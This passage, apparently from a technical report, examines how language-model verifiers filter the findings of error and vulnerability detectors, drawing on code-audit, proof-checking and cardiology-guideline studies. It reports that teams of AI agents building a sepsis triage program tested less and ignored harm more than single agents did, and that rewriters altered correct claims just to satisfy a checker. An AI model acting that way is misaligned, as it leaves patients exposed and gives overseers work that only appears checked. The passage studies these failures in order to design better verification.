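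Models may also check a claim that code is safe less carefully than a claim that it is dangerous. In *Trusting the Tool*, eight models audited functions with notes attached, some of them invented. Five of the eight caught significantly fewer real vulnerabilities, by 11 to 19 percentage points, when a missing safety check was wrongly noted as present. Accuracy never fell significantly when a check in repaired code was wrongly noted as missing, because the models looked for the check and found it.

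A verifier that reads or writes "this value has already been checked" might go wrong in the same way. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because its notes appeared to come from an analysis tool and the models were auditing whole functions. Testing each note in a separate call, then showing the model which notes had failed, recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and not significant.

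### Which kinds of error verify well

The losses in the OWASP Benchmark were concentrated in a few categories:

| Type of vulnerability | Real vulnerabilities dismissed by SWE-agent on Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| LDAP injection and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing security setting on a cookie | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77% |
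| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four categories contain 27% of the vulnerable programs but account for about 290 of the 314 losses. In the other seven categories, the agent dismissed about 2% of the real vulnerabilities.

Injection flaws are well suited to verification here because the agent can trace outside input through the code line by line and establish whether it can reach a dangerous operation. One harmless program uses fixed text instead of the user's input if (7 × 18) + 106 is greater than 200. That is always true, so the input never reaches the database. A single-prompt check had labeled the program vulnerable because it treated both branches as possible, while the agent did the arithmetic. Real projects contain fewer puzzles this neat, so the benchmark probably overstates how well the method would work on them.

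The information available to the verifier matters more than the name of the category. Xiong and Zhang's agent, which had the source code, dismissed 1% of real SQL injections, while Sun and colleagues' verifier, which had only the web application's responses, dismissed 72%. The models and test programs differed too, but the responses often lacked the evidence needed to tell a real injection from a false one.

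When a warning concerns weak encryption or hashing, the code usually shows which algorithm the program uses, but the verdict depends on a rule about which algorithms are acceptable. Xiong and Zhang found that the agent sometimes dismissed these warnings as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that weren't there. A written list of forbidden algorithms might help more than a longer search of the code.

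The agents also kept many false warnings about encryption, often because they had found a different problem. These programs send error details to the user, which may be a weakness but is unrelated to encryption. DeepSeek Chat was especially prone to this mistake. Running it inside SWE-agent turned 145 correct dismissals into false alarms, and the agent's explanations often cited error messages or cookie settings unrelated to the original warning. A verifier therefore needs instructions to judge only the reported error, and any new problems should go back to the detector as separate findings.

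At Tencent, the methods did best on warnings about division by zero, which follow simple and consistent patterns. They did worst on null pointers, where a false warning often depends on complex conditions elsewhere in the code. The functions containing the warnings that every method got wrong averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than usual. In radiology, the difficult cases were disputes over equivalent wording, which a model can't settle by reading the report if it doesn't know how clinicians use the terms.

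A team could therefore let a verifier discard only the kinds of finding it handles well and send the rest to a person. On the OWASP Benchmark, withholding the four worst categories from the agent would have cut the losses from 314 to about 25, and the agent would still have removed more than 900 of the 1,303 false alarms. The team would have to measure retention for each category on its own detector's findings, because a category that was safe with one web scanner accounted for all the losses with another.

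## How independent the verifier is

A verifier can reject a false finding only if it doesn't repeat the mistake that produced it. It may avoid the mistake because it works in a separate conversation, is a different model, or is a more capable one. Developers often change two or three of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

In Agarwal's campaign, three agents examined how wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, erases private keys for the signature scheme ML-DSA. All three read the same passage of the specification and adopted the same wrong byte order. A fourth agent, which started without their conversation, noticed the shared misreading. Agarwal presents this as a success for fresh reviewers, but the fourth agent also ran on a more capable model, so either difference could explain the result.

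### The same model in a new session, or another model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to separate these effects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each text, 150 in all. The same model and three others then reviewed the texts under ten set-ups, with three runs per text in each set-up, for a total of 900 sessions.

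The reviewers had to find the errors themselves, so in this report's terms they are detectors. The experiment shows how often different reviewers miss the same errors, but not how well they judge another model's findings.

| Reviewer | Session | Sees the original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | same as the writer's | yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
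| Claude Opus 4.6, as a sub-agent | new | yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | no | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | new | yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | new | no | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | new | yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | new | no | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

(The table leaves out a tenth set-up, a repeated review in the same session. Song averaged F1 over sessions, so it doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

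Moving the same model to a new session raised F1 by only 1.5 points, which is not significant, and hardly changed which errors the model found. A review in the old session and one in a new session shared about 60% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% for two reviews in new sessions. An earlier report by Song, which Agarwal cites in support of fresh reviewers, found a significant advantage for new sessions, but its test used only the first of the three runs.

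GPT-5.4 scored highest, though not significantly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside model, did no better than the model that wrote the texts.

Different models found partly different errors. In the first run, the new-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review matched 64, with 35 in common. Together they matched 85, or 56.7%. Two new-session reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together matched only 64, or 42.7%, a significant difference. The two models still tended to miss the same errors, since independent reviews would have matched about 96 together on average.

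Much of the gain may have come from the outside model's strength. The second Claude review was itself weak, since the model's other two runs matched only 37 and 29 errors. On the 29 texts without a failed session, Song found that the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and a pair of GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. That 4.1-point gain is not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the mixed pair yielded only two more errors.

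The best reviewer also seems to depend on the material. On code, Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 had 42.1% and Claude had 24.5%, and every set-up with an outside reviewer beat every same-model set-up. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Outside models add false alarms of their own. A keyword search attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist.

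The measurements have serious weaknesses. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It could count a finding as correct if it cited the right line but described the wrong problem, and it counted real errors that had not been planted as false alarms. The keywords were Korean, like the texts, but 20 of the 30 new-session Claude reviews in the first run were in English.

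The records of the Claude reviews also lack the model's raw output. Song excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. With that run included, the new session's lead would have been 4.1 points instead of 1.5. Each level of capability had only one outside model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a reviewer's capability from the effect of using a different model. A check on public data from another benchmark found a difference of only 0.5 points between mixed and same-model pairs, but it used models from early 2024 and a different kind of task.

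### How far models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025), the largest study of shared errors, used existing answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

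Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company: models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore share a larger proportion of their errors than two weak models from one company. A more accurate verifier still makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are more likely to match the detector's.

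Models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance even without similar training, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and people choose them too. Either way, if the detector reports a finding for a bad reason, the verifier will probably accept it for the same reason.

To express such overlap as a number of votes, researchers use the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between judges' errors. A panel of $k$ judges then carries about as much information as

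$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. About half of the wrong verdicts on those items reported a contradiction that wasn't there, which is also one of the commonest false alarms in radiology reports.

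*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 when the judges came from the same model family and 0.34 when they came from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family count as 1.31 independent votes and two from different families as 1.49, so even a second judge from a different family adds only about half a vote.

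A large majority of judges can also be wrong, even when the judges are models from different companies. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges from seven companies vote on whether 3,241 programs were correct. The majority was wrong 569 times, and in 370 of those cases at least five of the seven judges chose the wrong verdict. Errors that all the judges share set the floor described earlier.

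Weighting the votes can recover part of the loss. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gave less weight to verifiers whose errors depended on those of other models, and got more accurate results than a majority vote did. A team needs items with known answers to measure this dependence.

### Checking work from the same family

Shared errors matter most when a model checks its own work. Across 37 open models and nine benchmarks, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared verifiers on their own answers, answers from their own model family and answers from other families. The gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked another family's.

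As verifiers, more accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model families, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar in wording and content to those of the model being checked, even when the two models came from different families. A different company is therefore only a rough sign that a verifier is independent.

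Strong models may have gained so little from checking themselves for two other reasons. Many had already checked their work while solving the problem. The Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Strong models also leave less room for improvement, because the study measures gain against the solver's own accuracy. A strong verifier can therefore produce a larger gain when it checks a weaker model from another family, whether or not its errors are independent of the solver's.

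Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. If the detector reports a nonexistent error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, a verifier with the same gap has little basis for rejecting the report.

A related problem is self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour text written by itself or a model from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found self-preference in all four model families it tested. Much of the effect was related to the probability the judging model assigned to the text. A verifier may similarly favour an explanation from a detector in the same family, because it resembles what the verifier would write.

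Verifiers from other model families raise objections that the original model doesn't, but those objections aren't always correct. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to check actuarial exam questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. o3 flagged about three in five drafts, far more than a model flagged when checking its own drafts in preliminary runs. Nobody counted how many of the flags were justified, so some of the difference may be false alarms.

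Agarwal's final review by a model from another family offers somewhat better evidence. It rejected about five candidates that had passed every earlier stage, which is 3% of all rejections but about one in eight of the candidates that reached it. In one project, the outside model also found three bugs that reviewers from the first family had missed, and mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that they had approved. Agarwal did not try an equally fresh reviewer from the first family at this stage, so some of the improvement may come from the extra review rather than the change of model family.

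### How capable the verifier has to be

If checking is easier than solving, a cheaper model might check well enough. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, ranged from 76.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

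On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger models did, but their rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points. When asked about the same proof three times, the smaller models were also up to 25% less likely to give the same verdict each time.

Naik and colleagues describe two ways the open model gpt-oss-120b accepted bad proofs. In one case, it repeated the proof's faulty step and declared it valid. In another, it invented the missing argument and treated the proof as complete. A verifier of findings could make the same mistakes with a detector's reasoning, either repeating a bad objection or improving it until it looks sound.

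Better instructions recovered much of the difference. One prompt uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by asking it to repair the proof and to reject the proof if the repair was more than trivial. With twelve such prompts, gpt-oss-120b identified 137 of 140 known errors at least once, while the strictest single prompt identified 108. A second model had located the errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its annotations. The prompts also raised more false alarms, on up to 37.3% of valid proofs.

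For practical use, the researchers chose a milder mixture of twelve calls and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. On one of the three test sets, this raised the smallest Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as that of the large models. A team may therefore be able to use a smaller verifier from a different family if it runs several differently worded checks and tests the combination for false alarms.

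### Verifiers that accept too readily

Some verifiers agree with almost everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. Each piece of feedback pointed out a problem, suggested a change or explained the code, so most of it resembled a detector's findings. The judges usually accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (retention), but also over 75% of the invalid feedback (the pass-through rate).

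Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem. The table shows the results these rates would give for 1,000 pieces of feedback with the same share invalid. The first row uses 96% and 25% as typical values.

| Verifier | Valid feedback kept | Invalid feedback rejected | Valid feedback lost per 1,000 | Invalid feedback removed per 1,000 | Odds multiplied by |
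|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single judge | 96% | 25% | 37 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 150 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Reject if any 4 of the 14 judges object | 95.5% | 30.9% | 42 | 23 | 1.4 |

Even the judges that accepted nearly everything discarded more valid feedback than invalid, because there was so little invalid feedback to remove. With a noisier detector, the same judge would do less harm but still help little. Given 90 true and 990 false findings, it would remove about 248 of the false ones and about four of the true ones, raising precision only from 8.3% to 10.4%.

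A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges called it invalid worked slightly better, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose that threshold. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some verifiers accept too many findings, but some of those in the previous section dismissed many real vulnerabilities. A team therefore has to measure both retention and pass-through before deciding whether its verifier needs stricter or more lenient instructions.

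### What to withhold from the verifier

Developers can leave the detector's reasoning out of the verifier's prompt in the hope that the verifier will examine the material itself instead of following the detector's argument. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) gives some reason to do this. An auditing model reviewed the work of chains of agents and was told that there might be no defect. In 7,996 sound cases where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor never claimed a defect. In sound cases where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with one set of agents and 62.6% with another.

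With the second set, the auditor claimed a defect more often after a false alarm (74.7%) than in cases that had a real defect (40.4%). The auditor seems to mostly repeat what it has read. But the same details may have misled the agent and the auditor separately, in which case hiding the alarm from the auditor would not have helped.

Agarwal gave agents different amounts of information at different stages. In the first round, agents told to disprove a candidate received only the claim, not the supporting argument. In the second, one agent received the full analysis, another received only the claim, and a third, more capable agent received a selected summary. Agarwal gave more weight to disagreement from the agent without the analysis than to agreement among the informed agents. The campaign had no comparison run in which every agent saw everything, so the benefit of withholding information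 remains unmeasured.

Withholding the detector's reasoning can also lead the verifier to dismiss real findings. For the Android driver bug from the previous section, a verifier told only that the loop may write past the end of a list would see the check above the loop and might dismiss the finding. If the verifier also had the detector's observation that the program shortens the number after the check, it would know where to look.

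Hiding the original requirements from the reviewer is a separate choice, and Song's results suggest that it helps in some cases and hurts in others. It raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code but rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. This may be because a reviewer needs to know what a program should do, but can judge much of a script from the text alone. These differences are untested, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero.

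A reasonable compromise is to give the verifier the source material, the exact claim, its location and the rules that apply, but not the detector's confidence, its severity rating or the number of agents that agreed. If the finding depends on a long chain of steps, the verifier can test each step as a separate claim. When it is important to keep true findings, a second verifier can read the full argument, and a person can review the cases where the two disagree.

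### When agents leave the check to each other

Adding verifiers can also weaken the checking if each one treats the overall result as another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, but the required cost was too low to make this possible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

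Each team had one manager and eight coders, with each coder responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two smaller or older models, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

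In transcripts of the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. They also noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it once they had. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The explanation fitted the news task less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there with only one model.

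Requiring reviewers to approve each part did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make their reviews reliable either. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file.

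Srinivasan and colleagues studied software development teams, so their results apply to detector and verifier loops only by analogy, but these loops divide the work in a similar way. The detector has instructions to report doubtful cases because a verifier will check them. A verifier that treats the facts as already established may check only whether the argument follows. Its instructions should therefore make it responsible for confirming the quoted text and the facts behind the finding. If there are several verifiers, one must examine the complete case and have the authority to overrule the others.

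## Checking claims in generated text

When a system checks a model's own answer, the items are the factual claims in that answer, and a finding is an allegation that one of them is false or unsupported. Many such systems then edit the answer without showing anyone the finding. A false alarm can therefore do more harm than wasting a reviewer's time, because the system may delete a correct claim or replace it with a wrong one.

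### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model check its own answer in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the draft's claims.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using those answers.

In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked separately about their birthplaces, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, so the last step could remove both names. The model apparently had knowledge that it didn't use when writing the list. Llama 65B, the model in the main experiments, also did better on individual questions. It answered about 70% of them correctly, while about 17% of the entries in its lists were right.

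Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft, so it can easily repeat the draft's mistakes. In the two-step version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. In a final version, the model also compares each answer with the draft before the rewrite.

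| Version | Right entries per list | Wrong entries per list | Facts per biography | Share of those facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 16.6 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 12.8 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 11.7 | 63.7% |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 12.3 | 71.4% |

The joint version, which left the draft visible, removed two thirds of the wrong list entries, and hiding the draft helped further. The explicit comparison improved the biographies more than hiding the draft did. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final entries were right when the model answered open questions in separate prompts, compared with 19% for yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

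The two-step version cut wrong entries in the lists by 77%, but it also cut right ones by 36%. The biographies lost less correct content. Multiplying the columns of the table gives about 9.3 supported facts per biography before checking and 8.8 after the best version, while unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5. On short factual questions with several answers each, the share of expected answers the model gave rose from 38% to 46%.

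### When self-checking makes answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop it as soon as the answer was right, so revision could never make a correct answer wrong. Without the key, accuracy fell after revision.

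| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when the key says the answer is right | Revised twice without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Some earlier gains also came from a weak first prompt. In one writing task, the feedback prompt contained a better explanation of the requirements than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and the revised draft scored 75.1%.

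Both sets of results can be true because the two procedures give the model different tasks. Chain-of-Verification breaks one long request into short questions that the model answers more reliably, and its better versions hide the draft from the model while it answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models reread their own reasoning and often failed to identify whether it was correct.

The starting accuracy also differed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, splits the effect of a revision into two rates. If a share $A$ of the first answers is right, and the revision fixes a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

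$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A\,h.$$

Only 17% of the entries in the Chain-of-Verification lists were right, so revision could fix many errors with little risk of spoiling correct entries. GPT-4 got 95.5% of school maths answers right before revision. Just to maintain that accuracy, it had to fix wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. This is the same base-rate problem as before, with correct answers in place of sound reports.

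One of Zhang's own tests shows how much the starting point matters. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, and accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. At a starting accuracy of 80%, the same rates would have cost 8 points. (A score of 17% on school maths is so low that the second prompt may partly have made up for a poor first one, as in the writing task.)

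### Newer models and reasoning models

Reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate round of self-checking has less to fix. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 mostly recovered from errors planted in its reasoning, while the success rates of the other models fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points.

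*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested what another round adds, as did Zhang. The last two columns of the table show shares of all questions.

| Model and test | Source | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic formulas | Stav and colleagues | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
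| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard reasoning tasks with open answers | Stav and colleagues | 80.9% → 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert multiple-choice exam | Stav and colleagues | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | Zhang | 79.5% → 86.1% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths | Zhang | 92.5% → 92.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The logic task asks for true and false values that satisfy a formula, which are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. None of the five models Stav and colleagues tested changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong on this task. But on the expert exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned more than a quarter of its right answers, and its small net gain is not statistically significant. The Phi result is hard to interpret because about half of the model's first attempts hit a length limit.

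The gains nearly vanish on open-ended work. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models up to five attempts at each of 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Unaided, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. When the prompt listed the requirements that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. That list came from the grading checklist, so it served much the same purpose as the answer key in the earlier studies. The models could use accurate criticism but could rarely produce it. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and later ones may be better critics.

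*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) retested Chain-of-Verification on newer models. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and fell by 1.4 points on everyday knowledge. On GPQA, it rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so some of the gain probably came from repairing unusable first answers.

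In the same study, Reflexion, an early self-critique method, lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 69.5% without external tools to supply evidence and raised it to 88.0% with them.

### Checking answers against cardiology guidelines

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined every error that such a system flagged. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), most of them based on real patients, and an internist approved each one. The pipeline has five stages:

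1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer of six or seven sentences from memory, without hedging.
2. GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into single claims and marks each as a statement about the guideline or about the patient.
3. For each guideline claim, a search retrieves the five closest passages.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judges the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable, using only those passages. Claims about the patient count as unverifiable.
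5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims. The system then splits and checks the new answer, for up to three rounds of rewriting.

Masimov and colleagues call the fourth stage a verifier, but it does a detector's job, and nothing rechecks its findings before the rewrite.

Three runs of the pipeline with each of four retrieval set-ups produced 1,920 final answers. The first round of checking refuted 606 claims. Of these, 284 (47%) actually contradicted the guideline, 235 agreed with it, 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different edition. Counting every refuted claim as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the hallucination count.

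The check also missed errors. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the model's verdicts and found five wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After weighting the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. The check caught 284 errors, so its estimated recall is about 39%, with an uncertainty range of 23% to 75%.

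#### Better passages, slightly better findings

| Retrieval set-up | Claims refuted | Really wrong | Precision | Distinct errors found, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables as single passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| One passage per recommendation | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Same, limited to the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Same, limited to the right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

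Using smaller passages revealed more real contradictions but also produced more false alarms. Limiting the search to the right section improved both precision and the number of errors found, presumably because it excluded similar recommendations for other patients. The differences are small, and the best set-up used the sections from which Masimov and colleagues had written each question, whereas a working system would have to identify those sections itself.

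Even with that help, half of the findings were false, so retrieval wasn't the only weakness. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) similarly found that web search generally helped models detect and correct false claims more than turning on their reasoning did, but that strong models gained little.

Repeating the whole process found more errors. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors a run didn't flag may never have appeared in its answer.

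#### What the rewrites did

Of the 59 distinct errors, the pipeline cleanly corrected 38 and weakened another 8 into more defensible claims. The rewrites also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had refuted although the guideline agreed with them. The rewriter had been told to fix problems that didn't exist, and the easiest way to pass the check was to change the claim.

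In 85% to 95% of runs, the loop ended because the checker had no more objections, which doesn't rule out errors the checker missed. In the other runs, the final answers still contained 76 refuted claims. Of these, 49 were actually wrong, including 17 that the rewrites had introduced.

Masimov and colleagues report a drop from 284 hallucinated claims to 32 wrong answers, or 1.7% of all answers. If both figures count claims, the drop is from 284 to 49, which is about sixfold instead of ninefold. The 1.7% also excludes wrong claims that the checker accepted. If the estimate of 452 such claims is right, there was about one for every four first drafts, and the rewriter had no instruction to change them.

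A verifier between the fourth and fifth stages might have prevented some of the damage. Masimov and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 findings again, with the same prompt and passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors and 149 of the 322 other findings. Discarding the findings it rejected would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but lost 50 real errors. It would also have stopped 20 of 44 harmful rewrites. The improvement is modest, perhaps because the second judge was given the same evidence as the first and was the model that had written the answers.

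### How splitting an answer creates false alarms

Suppose an answer says that the newer anticoagulant pills suit most patients with atrial fibrillation but not those with a mechanical heart valve. If the splitter drops the condition and produces the claim "the newer pills are unsuitable", a checker that retrieves the guideline's general recommendation will refute a claim the answer never made.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, sorted splitting errors into four kinds: the splitter leaves out context, produces vague claims (such as one about "the aircraft" without its name), cuts simple facts into redundant pieces, or changes the meaning. On single statements from Wikipedia, a strong checker called MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% without splitting and 71.1% when a splitter produced about four claims per statement. A weaker checker, AlignScore, improved from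 54.8% to 56.9%. A strong checker gains less from simpler claims than a weak one does, and the splitter's errors still reduce its accuracy.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how much of the loss came from false alarms, but the scoring rule shows how they can arise. Hu and colleagues combined the claims' support scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, and rejected texts that scored below 0.5. If two parts of a true statement score 0.95 and a badly worded third part scores 0.2, the combined score is

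$$\frac{3}{1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.2} = 0.42,$$

and the system rejects the whole statement.

Longer texts benefit more from splitting, up to a point. For texts made of nine statements, the F1 score rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For a single statement, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.85 as the number of parts rose from one to nine. Having a model find and repair splitting errors recovered much of the loss in some tests. On a set of ChatGPT answers, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%.

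A careful splitter may cause few problems. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking veterinary answers, reports faults in 11 of 120 splits inspected by hand. Most were minor, and there were no invented or missing claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helped only when each part came with its own evidence. Giving every part the same passages for the whole claim sometimes made the results worse.

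### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim that the available evidence doesn't support may still be true. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the example of a summary stating that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source confirms the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date, which could still be correct.

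The cardiology pipeline rewrites only refuted claims. This protects correct statements that the guideline doesn't cover, but it also leaves in any made-up claim that no passage contradicts. The same approach could miss many errors in other material, since *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that factual errors in long answers more often lacked support than contradicted the evidence.

A system that acts on every unsupported claim catches more inventions, but it treats each gap in its documents as an error in the answer. That is reasonable for a summary, which should contain only what its source says. For a medical answer, it makes more sense to mark the claim as unconfirmed or search further. (For claims about what a program does, running it can settle the matter.)

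### Deleting claims or correcting them

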